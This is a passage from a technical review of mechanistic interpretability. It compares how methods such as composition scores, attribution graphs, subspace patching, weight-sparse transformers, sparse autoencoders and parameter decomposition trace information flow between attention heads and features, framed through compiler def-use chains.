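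The 2024 method works on raw scores and ignores the competition between positions. In a follow-up, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) tried to find the features that cause a head to attend to a given pair of tokens. Their poster on the same work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the goal as the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. As a stand-in for the softmax, they measured how much higher a head's score was for one token than its average score for the others.

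Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that this stand-in had included many spurious components. Their version treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the true attention weight, including the softmax, and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The resulting graphs are much smaller.

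| Task | Model | Average links, 2025 method | Average links, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Gender of a pronoun | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
| Gender of a pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |

A small graph can leave out writes that were used. Suppose two heads each add 5 to a score that must be at least 8 for the later head to attend. Removing either write prevents the attention, so the procedure lists one and stops, whereas a def-use chain would include both. The method finds only a few writes without which the later head would not have attended.

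The best evidence for the view that a chain exists only for a given input comes from the 2026 traces of different prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the indirect-object task fell into distinct groups according to the order of the two names. In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small differences in wording. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed different signals between them. A language model could find a fitting short description for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. These figures all come from one kind of task, and a description only had to fit the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text.

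### Links that are linear for one prompt

*Attribution graphs*, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, connect features instead of heads. The method replaces each MLP layer with a *transcoder*, a wider and sparsely active substitute that has learned to reproduce the layer's output, and treats the transcoder's units as features. It then holds every attention pattern and every normalisation divisor at the value it had on the prompt. With both fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, and the strength of a link is

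```
link from s to t = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t on this prompt)
```

The virtual weight here includes any frozen attention heads on the route. Suppose feature s has activation 3 and writes at position j, and a head moves that write to position i with an attention weight of 0.5, where feature t reads it. The product of t's read direction, the head's OV matrix and s's write direction is 0.8, and the divisor for t's reading is 2, ignoring the head's own divisor. The link is then 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.6. On a prompt where the attention weight is 0.05 and the other values are the same, the link is 0.06.

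The 0.8 comes from the weights, and the other three numbers come from the input. The links into a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant and whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so the graph is an exact account of the substitute model on that prompt. It describes the original model only as accurately as the transcoders reproduce it. To get a version that doesn't depend on one prompt, some researchers scale each virtual weight by how often its two features are active together.

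Freezing the attention patterns makes every link linear, but it also removes the queries and keys, the part of the computation that Franco and Crovella trace. A graph for the indirect-object sentence can then show that a name mover copied "Mary" from position 2 to position 14, but it omits half of the circuit's chain because it can't show that the S-inhibition heads made the name mover attend to position 2.

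### A use with no definition

Most of these methods copy or measure whole head outputs. If a feature is one direction among many, a more precise test would copy only the amount along that direction from one run to another. With a direction v of length 1, and with h and h′ as the activations on the two prompts, the patched activation is

```
h + ((h′ − h) · v) v
```

A popular way to find v is *distributed alignment search*, which trains the direction until the patch changes the model's answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use.

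Their toy network takes a number x, stores (x, 0, x) in three hidden units, and outputs 2 times the second unit plus the third, which is x. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch used the variation in the first unit, which the output ignores, to make the second unit nonzero. In def-use terms, the last layer reads the second unit, but the only value there on every normal run is zero, and the patch supplied the definition.

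Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Its 3,072 hidden units write into a stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in these hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8, each to carry the order of the two names. They then patched each direction between sentences with the names in opposite order. In the table, a score above 100% in the third column means that the patched model ranks the wrong name higher on average.

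| Location | Part replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, hidden units | All of it | −8% | 0% |
| | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | Learned direction, minus the part with no effect on the stream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | All of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | Learned direction, minus the part the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

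When they removed the unread part of each direction, the direction in the stream kept its effect, but the direction in the MLP lost most of its effect. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there that changed the answers, with an even stronger effect. They acknowledged that the MLP might instead contain two real signals about name order that cancel each other on normal runs, but thought this unlikely because it would have to be true of almost every MLP between two communicating heads.

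Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who included the inventors of the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that, by the same test, the toy network's third unit would also count as an illusion, even though it plainly carries x. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

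The counterexample depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45, although the patching formula calls for length 1. Rescaling it gives the direction (0, 0.894, 0.447), a patched activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8), and an output of 5, which is the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. Rescaling still doesn't make the test valid in the toy network. With a single output, only one direction has any effect, and the misleading direction has the same component along it, so it would pass too. The toy network can therefore illustrate a dormant pathway, but it can't show whether the test detects one.

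They object that the GPT-2 result shows nothing, because the patch flips only 4% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. By the logit-difference measure, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as removing half the effect, though no answer changes. This is a fair criticism, but counting flipped answers is too coarse for single components. When they trained a direction in each head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, so their measure would also dismiss 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had shown to be S-inhibition heads in the circuit.

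Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a better baseline, a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the MLP, patching the whole state gives −8% and patching the learned direction gives 46.7%, so the rest of the state must contribute about −55 points. On a normal run the name movers read only the layer's total write, which carries almost nothing that favours the right name's position. The layer therefore has no working link to the name movers for this feature, whether its hidden signals are dormant or cancel out. Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals a fact about the network, since the later heads would respond to such a write. But this is only a possible use, which the weights already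 show, and Makelov and colleagues are right that the model does not make it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most such excesses to the training objective. Searches that reward a bigger change in the answer pick out directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally offset, even at places where replacing the whole state has no significant effect. When they changed only the objective, to target the change the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. The direction in the residual stream has this problem too, since its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole stream. The name movers do read the signal it marks, but the size of its effect overstates how much they get from it.

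## The view that storage must be separated first

Composition scores and path patching both need endpoints, and researchers usually choose whole attention heads. Others object that one head can write several unrelated things, so they want to divide the residual stream into cells before asking what writes and reads each one.

### Cells before chains

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) argues for separating storage first by comparing a neural network to a compiled program. It matches the network's parameters to the program's binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables. A reader can't interpret `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight only describes how one activation affects another, so interpreting it requires knowing what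 those activations represent. Someone reverse-engineering a binary starts with undivided memory and has to decide which bytes belong together before working out what they mean.

Olah thinks this step is unavoidable because activations have so many dimensions. Checking every combination of ten settings per coordinate in a stream of width 768 would take 10⁷⁶⁸ trials. If the coordinates were separate variables that could be understood one at a time, 7,680 trials would be enough. Program memory is just as high-dimensional, and people understand it because it splits into separate variables. The attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues expanded into paths are an exception, since every path runs from tokens to logits. Olah likens them to a function that can be described by its arguments and return value alone.

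The argument contains a circularity, which Olah partly concedes by adding that x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. Compilers often build variables out of def-use chains. In the six-instruction function at the start, instructions 1 and 5 both define RAX and both definitions reach instruction 6, so a compiler can join their chains into one variable. The value that instruction 6 leaves in RAX is a different variable, though it sits in the same register. A compiler can work in this order because the processor's designers had already divided the storage into registers. Def-use chains therefore need storage to be divided into cells first, but the variables can be identified later.

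Olah expected many of the cells to be neurons. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors giving each neuron one feature, much as byte instructions encourage programmers to keep related bits in the same byte. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the residual stream has no activation function.

### Separation by construction

One way to get cells is to build them in. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. One of them computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

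```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages `is_x` over them. The compiler gives each variable its own subspace of the stream, orthogonal to the others. `tokens` has one coordinate for each possible letter and `indices` has one for each position, while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are single numbers. The program has only a few def-use chains.

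| Definition | Cell | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the letter | `tokens` | MLP in layer 1 |
| Embedding of the position | `indices` | Queries and keys of the head in layer 2 |
| MLP in layer 1 | `is_x` | Values of the head in layer 2 |
| Head in layer 2 | `frac_prevs` | Output |

On the input "xacx", the MLP writes 1, 0, 0 and 1 into `is_x` at the four positions. At the last position, the head attends equally to all four, reads those values, and writes their average, 0.5, into `frac_prevs`. The weights alone determine these links between writes and reads exactly, because the product of a write matrix and a read matrix is zero unless the two share a cell, and the compiled models have no layer normalisation to complicate the readings.

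Lindner and colleagues then compressed the residual stream. They added one trained matrix that projects the stream into fewer dimensions, used its transpose to expand the stream again whenever a component reads it, and froze everything else. They trained the matrix to keep the model's behaviour the same. It mainly preserved the cells that the answer depends on and could drop others, such as the coordinates for letters other than "x". When cells have to share dimensions, there are more def-use chains. Suppose the directions of `is_x` and `frac_prevs` end up with a cosine of 0.2. At the last position of "xacx", the output then reads 0.5 from the head plus 0.2 × 1 from the MLP, or 0.7. The MLP now has a direct link to the output that is not in the source program.

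Compiled weights show only that a transformer can hold separate cells, since a person wrote the program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) uses training to find the program instead. Each module learns which existing cells to read and writes its result to a new cell. This imposes static single assignment form on the network, because no two modules write to the same name. Each attention head also has to follow a discrete rule for which key matches which query, so the researchers could automatically convert a trained model into a readable Python program. On a small in-context learning task, a two-layer model learned the induction chain, in which one head copied the previous token into a new cell and the next head matched its query against that cell.

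On small problems these models did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size, but they fell behind as the sequences and vocabularies grew. Another drawback is that the stream has to widen with every module added, because each module gets a private cell. Ordinary transformers avoid this by letting modules' writes overlap.

### Separation by training

A less strict constraint lets training determine the storage cells and limits only how many of them each component can read or write. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read or write only a few *residual channels*, the individual coordinates of the stream.

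Sparse weights also single out one set of coordinates for the residual stream, which an ordinary transformer lacks. Rotating a sparse model's stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would fill those matrices with nonzero weights. The model is therefore sparse only in its original coordinates, so a channel number can serve as a register name.

To find the part of a model that does one job, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of *nodes* that could still do the task well. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values), or one component's read or write of one residual channel. They replaced every node outside the set with its average activation. The circuits in a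 sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its main links fit in a table.

| Definition | Written at | Use | Reader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the opening quotation mark | Opening mark | MLP neurons in layer 0 | Opening mark |
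| "This is a quotation mark", channel 985 | Opening mark | Key of a head in layer 10 | End of string |
| "Double or single", channel 460 | Opening mark | Value of the same head | End of string |
| Head's copy of the type, channel 83 | End of string | Unembedding | End of string |

Channel 460 is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. The head's query is nearly constant, so the key alone determines where it attends. Together, the two neurons, the key channel, and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few connections, an analyst might find the chain by listing the weights, without starting from a task. Other circuits would be harder to find this way. The nodes in the main circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217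 more.

The bracket circuit was a proper test of the chains because the researchers used it to predict mistakes. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and writes the result to channel 1249 as a measure of nesting depth. A later head compares that depth with a threshold. If the model counts this way, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long list should dilute the average enough that the model closes a nested list with one. Both errors occurred, and the long-list error also appeared in the unpruned model.

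A channel can still have more than one definition. For example, layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249. Deleting layer 3's write raised the model's loss by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's write raised the loss by only 0.0007, so layer 3 seems mostly to amplify layer 2's signal. Gao and colleagues left layer 3's write out of their description and scaled up layer 2's to compensate, but a complete list of definitions would include both.

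Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser at a fixed size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the models interpretable. They don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

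They also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one that was already trained. They trained the sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' streams at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's "double or single" channel and translated the change into the ordinary model's stream, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark in a double-quoted string. A similar edit on another task worked less well. The bridges let the sparse model's channels serve as storage cells for the ordinary stream, though so far only for two features in a four-layer model.

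### Whether a small circuit belongs to the model

A search for the smallest set of nodes that gives the right answer may find a mechanism that the full model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked the circuits against the original models.

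As a check, Drori made up a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods,", the pruned model had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a network with no reason to do the nonsense task should not contain a circuit for it.

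In other circuits, pruning had changed how the components worked. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model. In the pruned model it attended equally to every token, and got the right answer only because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive on everything except names. One node was active for male names in the original model and for female names after pruning. A def-use chain drawn through either the head or the node would connect the right components but misdescribe what passed between them.

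The clearest failure concerns sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The original model was right on 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the shortcut and were wrong on nearly all same-gender sentences.

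Layer normalisation partly explains how so few nodes can suffice. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 towards the right answer and the divisor is 5, so the unembedding reads 2. If pruning keeps one of the ten, and removes so much else that the divisor falls to 0.5, the unembedding still reads 2. Holding the divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger, and made them more faithful in one model but less faithful in another.

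Drori blames the pruning procedure rather than sparse training, which seems right, but part of the problem may come from Drori's change to that procedure. Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues also had evidence for their circuits that Drori lacked, including mistakes they predicted in the unpruned model. They acknowledge that their circuits fall short of stricter tests, such as replacing a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text.

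### Features as cells

Few people can retrain a model from scratch for the sake of analysis, so most work looks for cells in a finished one. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite the stream as a combination of a few entries from a long list of directions, called a dictionary:

```
f  = ReLU(W_enc x + b)
x' = W_dec f
```

Here x is the stream and x′ is its reconstruction. f may have many times more entries than x, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one input. Each entry of f is a candidate cell, and the matching column of W_dec is its write direction. Transcoders apply the same idea to the computation of an MLP layer, and attribution graphs get their nodes from them.

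The dictionary's output is a guess about which writes produced a vector. In the network that stored five features in two dimensions, features 1 and 3 together gave the same vector as a weaker feature 2. A dictionary that represents each vector with the fewest entries will report feature 2, and every chain drawn from that cell will start from a definition that never took place. How often this happens in a language model depends on which features occur together.

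The reconstruction is also incomplete, and whatever it misses has no cell. When the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries replaced the activations in a single layer of GPT-4, the model's loss rose to a level that 10% of its training would have been enough to reach. That figure doesn't show whether the remaining error consists of many unimportant details or a few missing cells.

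The number of cells also depends on the analyst. If the dictionary grows, one entry for French text may split into one for French news and another for French recipes. A component that reads French in general then has two chains instead of one, though the model hasn't changed. *Cross-layer transcoders*, whose units read at one layer and write to the outputs of several later ones, can instead lose steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose workings were known, these transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations. If an early layer computes B from A and a later layer computes C from B, the transcoder may compute C directly from A, which gives the right output but omits the link from B to C.

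Gao and colleagues also point out that circuits built from autoencoder features have run to thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links. Attribution graphs are smaller, they write, but don't fully explain attention patterns, and the weights between their features are so noisy that analysts need a particular prompt to get a clean graph. Even a perfect set of features would leave the virtual weights between them in superposition, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

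One objection is to the idea of a dictionary itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. If that holds generally, MLP layers already have usable cells, as Olah hoped, and new ones are needed mainly in the residual stream.

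In *lucius bushnaq s shortform*, a series of short posts, Bushnaq argues that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, (3, 1), and three later components read the first number, the second, and their sum. Each reading may be a meaningful variable, but adding three vectors, one for each, would count the same content twice. Similarly, an instruction can read EAX or AL, but they are overlapping parts of RAX and aren't counted as separate contents.

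### Separating the instructions instead

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid the problem by splitting the weights. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

```
W = sum over c of U_c V_cᵀ + Δ
```

A piece has one read direction, V_c, and one write direction, U_c. A matrix splits into such pieces in infinitely many ways. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of a piece that copies along (1, 0) and a piece that copies along (0, 1). It is also the sum of two pieces that copy along the diagonals. If every input lies along one of the axes, the axis pieces describe the matrix better, because each input uses only one of them but would use both diagonal pieces.

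The method therefore looks for pieces such that only a few are needed on any input. A second trained network estimates how important each piece is at each position, from 0 to 1. It must be possible to remove any combination of pieces with importance 0, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. The requirement covers combinations because errors can cancel. If one piece adds 3 to a reading and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as used. During training, an optimiser searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested the same remedy in a reply to Drori's post, after seeing the same cancellation when pruning graphs made from such pieces.

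Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a stream of width 768. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. When they varied the number of available pieces from half that total to four times it, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders kept adding features. This is good evidence that their way of dividing the model depends less on the analyst's choice of size than transcoders do.

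Most pieces in the attention layers extend over several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece, each active on nearly every token, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. An analyst who treats each head as an endpoint would record this interaction as several chains.

For "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One chain starts at the embedding of "princess", passes through two pieces of the first MLP layer that respond to women and female names among other things, and reaches a value piece in the last attention layer. An output piece in that layer writes at "lost" and raises the logit of "her". Removing this output piece changed the model's top prediction to "his". The researchers extracted two graphs for the prediction, one with the worst-case test and one without, and compared how well each held up.

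| What is switched on besides the graph | Probability of "her", 150 pieces | Probability of "her", 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random amounts of the other pieces | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| The most damaging amounts of the other pieces | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two chains and predict "her" better than the original model does. They are enough for that prediction, but they omit most of the pieces that suppress other predictions, so they are a poor record of the links the model uses. Even the graph with 150 pieces falls short of the original model in the worst case.

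The decomposition as a whole has the same weakness. The original model's loss is 2.71. Leaving out only the remainder, with all the pieces fully on, raises it to 2.72, but scaling each piece by its estimated importance raises it to 2.99, the level the model had reached after 9.4% of its training. A strong enough search for damaging combinations makes the outputs unrecognisable. Braun and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit harmless noise from unused pieces, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough.

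They also rewrote a definition by editing a piece in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of emoticons. They changed its write direction to that of the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without retraining, though the researchers say they picked an easy case. A conventional fine-tuning adapter trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

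In def-use terms, this method separates the instructions but leaves the storage shared. A piece of an output matrix is a definition with a single write direction, and a piece of a query, key or value matrix is a use with a single read direction. The write direction of one piece need not match the read direction of another, and the stream between them is as crowded as before. An analyst still has to estimate how strongly each use responds to each definition. The researchers do this with gradients computed for one prompt, which can misjudge a link through a saturated softmax. They also do not decompose the embedding and unembedding.

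### Slots that a model makes for itself

If separate storage is useful for computing with variables, a model might develop it unasked. Yiwei Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on short programs made of assignments, and asked it for the value of one variable. A simplified example is

```
a = 3
b = 7
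c = a
d = b
e = c
e ?
```

The answer is 3, found by following e to c, c to a, and a to its constant. The lines about b and d are distractors. Programs in the experiment needed up to four such steps. The model first guessed among the numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the top of the program, and finally followed the chains, with accuracy above 99%.

The researchers located the values by copying activations between runs on programs that differed in a constant. They concluded that the model uses the residual stream as addressable memory. It stores a variable's information at particular token positions, and specialised attention heads move it between positions as the chain unfolds.

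This is evidence for slots, but the slots are separated by position, and every transformer has a separate vector at each position. It doesn't show that the model divided a single vector into cells, and training only on assignments favors tidy storage more than training on ordinary text does.

Gao and colleagues found a similar circuit in a sparse model trained on Python code. The model has to remember whether a variable called `current` began as a set or as a string. One head copies the name `current` to the position of the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head uses it as a query, finds the matching key at that position, and copies back the variable's type. The name works as an address and the token position as a memory cell, so the second head loads from the right position only because the first head stored the name there.

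## Whether weight scores predict real use in larger models

The composition score C singled out the right pairs of heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick checked the score in GPT-2 small against the indirect-object circuit, whose links path patching had already traced. In that circuit, for example, S-inhibition head 7.9 reads from duplicate-token head 3.0, and name mover head 9.9 reads from 7.9. The known pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs that included a random head.

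### One shared direction among 64

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an earlier head writes along 64 directions of a stream of width 768, with equal gain on each, and a later head reads along 64 directions in the same way. One write direction coincides with one read direction, and all the others are at right angles. Whatever the earlier head writes along the shared direction, the later head reads in full, and a yes-or-no signal needs nothing more. C² averages the squared cosines over all 64 × 64 pairs of directions, and only one of them is not zero:

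```
C² = (1/64) × (1/64) × 1 = 1/4096
C  = 1/64 ≈ 0.016
```

Two heads with random directions score about 0.036, so the pair with a perfect channel scores less than half the chance level.

A more realistic estimate gives the other 63 directions of each head the overlap expected by chance. C is then about 0.039, compared with 0.036 for a random pair. This is nearly 8 standard deviations above chance, using the exact variance that Wang derives for random pairs. The pair still would not stand out among trained heads, because half of the K-composition pairs in GPT-2 small that score clearly above chance are at least 16 standard deviations above it. C becomes large only when the shared direction accounts for much of the gain in both heads. If it had 30% of the squared gain in each, C would be at least 0.3.

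### Splitting each head into pieces

Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each with one read direction and one write direction, and scored the pieces separately. In the example with a single shared direction, the piece that writes along it scores 0.125 against the whole later head, and the other 63 score zero.

The researchers number the pieces from 0 in order of gain, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest piece of S-inhibition head 8.6. Its score against name mover 9.9 is 5 standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. The highest of 64 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of 64 pieces doesn't explain the result. The other three S-inhibition heads also have one dominant piece each. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has two pieces with unusually high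 scores against the S-inhibition heads, and on random tokens the directions of these two pieces separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

To test whether the model uses such a piece, they set its gain to zero and ran the model on indirect-object sentences. They measured an *inhibition score*, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the top-scoring piece from an S-inhibition head lowered this score by 7% to 14% for three of the four heads and hardly changed it for the fourth, 7.3. These drops are substantial for deleting one of a head's 64 pieces, especially as the other S-inhibition heads still send their own signals.

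Next they kept only one piece in every S-inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the piece with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the piece with the largest gain. Most of the heads' gain therefore goes to something other than the signal that head 9.9 reads. C weights every direction by its gain, so for these heads it gives most weight to directions that matter little to the link.

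### A channel with two settings

Because each piece writes along a single line, the researchers could replace a head's whole output with a chosen point on that line. They did this for piece 8.10.1 on 200 sentences, half with the right name first and half with the repeated name first. Moving the output one way along the line made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The line therefore carries a position and not a name, which agrees with the earlier path-patching experiments. Random heads and other pieces did not have this effect.

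This is about as close to a register as weight analysis has come in an ordinary language model. The cell is one number wide, its values have a known meaning, and the researchers know some of its writers and at least one reader. They also addressed the objection that patching a direction can activate a path the model doesn't normally use. Swapping the signal in these directions between minimally different sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference and flipped 35% of the answers. The researchers took the directions from the weights rather than searching for ones with a large effect on the answer, which could have biased the choice.

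The same heads also matter in longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, followed by the same list shuffled with one object missing, and the model had to supply the missing object. One line could not direct 9.9 to every object, but a space made from three pieces (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10) could. Different regions of this space made 9.9 attend to different places in the list, but beyond about nine objects the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the three pieces to a suitable region raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. The researchers chose the region from the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows that the name mover responds to such a signal, but not that the model can compute the signal on its own.

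### Where splitting heads fails

The method failed on the link for which C is best known. Previous-token head 4.11 writes a record that induction head 5.5 reads through its keys, but no piece of 4.11 stood out. A likely reason is that this record has to identify the previous token, one of about 50,000, and so needs many directions. If two heads share all 64 directions equally, every piece scores the same 0.125 and none can be an outlier. Whole-head scores should work better in that case, and Wang later found that 4.11 has the highest K-composition score of any writer into each of GPT-2 small's five main induction heads. An analyst who doesn't know in advance how many directions a channel uses would therefore need both kinds of score.

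A harder test is whether a high weight score predicts an unknown link. Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the indirect-object circuit from the scores alone, but only by starting from piece 7.9.6, which they already knew to be important from runs of the model. They then searched all heads before layer 9 for the piece with the highest weight score against 9.9's queries and found 8.3.0, from a head outside the known circuit. Removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

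Head 8.3 may have a role on other text. The researchers noticed that it often attends to words that could plausibly come next, and tested this on 84 pairs of verbs and nouns. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave "book" about 35% of its attention, and about 5% when the verb didn't fit the noun. They then took excerpts of ordinary web text and added a large multiple of 8.3.0's write direction to the stream. The attention that 9.9 paid to the word 8.3 had chosen rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the results were inconsistent across excerpts. So the strongest link into 9.9 by weight has no measurable role in the task 9.9 is best known for, and there is only weak evidence that it has a role elsewhere.

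### Comparing subspaces without their gains

Others tried to repair the score by removing the gains. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the subspace an earlier head can write into with the subspace a later head's queries, keys or values can read. They measure the angles between the two. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are m angles, where m is 64 for GPT-2 small. The *projection kernel* adds up their squared cosines:

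```
PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + ... + cos² θ_m
```

Two planes in three-dimensional space that meet at 60 degrees share a line, so their first angle is 0 and their second is 60 degrees. Their kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. For 64-dimensional subspaces, the kernel can range from 0 to 64. It is also a version of C, because PK equals m²C² when every gain in both matrices is set to 1 inside these subspaces and 0 outside them, where m is the dimension of each subspace.

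Treating all gains as equal still doesn't make the pair with one shared direction stand out. Its kernel is 1, while random subspaces have a mean kernel of 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, according to Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula. The kernel instead helps when a few directions with large gain dominate C and hide how much the rest of the two subspaces overlap.

Across the 9,504 ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two scores rank pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.89 for links into queries, 0.84 for keys and 0.87 for values. Among pairs in the top 3% of either score, the correlations drop to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. This disagreement matters because analysts look for circuits among the top pairs, but the figures exaggerate it. Selecting pairs that rank high on at least one score includes pairs that are high on one and ordinary on the other, which lowers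 the correlation by itself. If the two scores were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.87, the same selection would reduce it to roughly 0.2, so selection alone could explain the drop for values. The negative correlations for queries and keys suggest a real difference.

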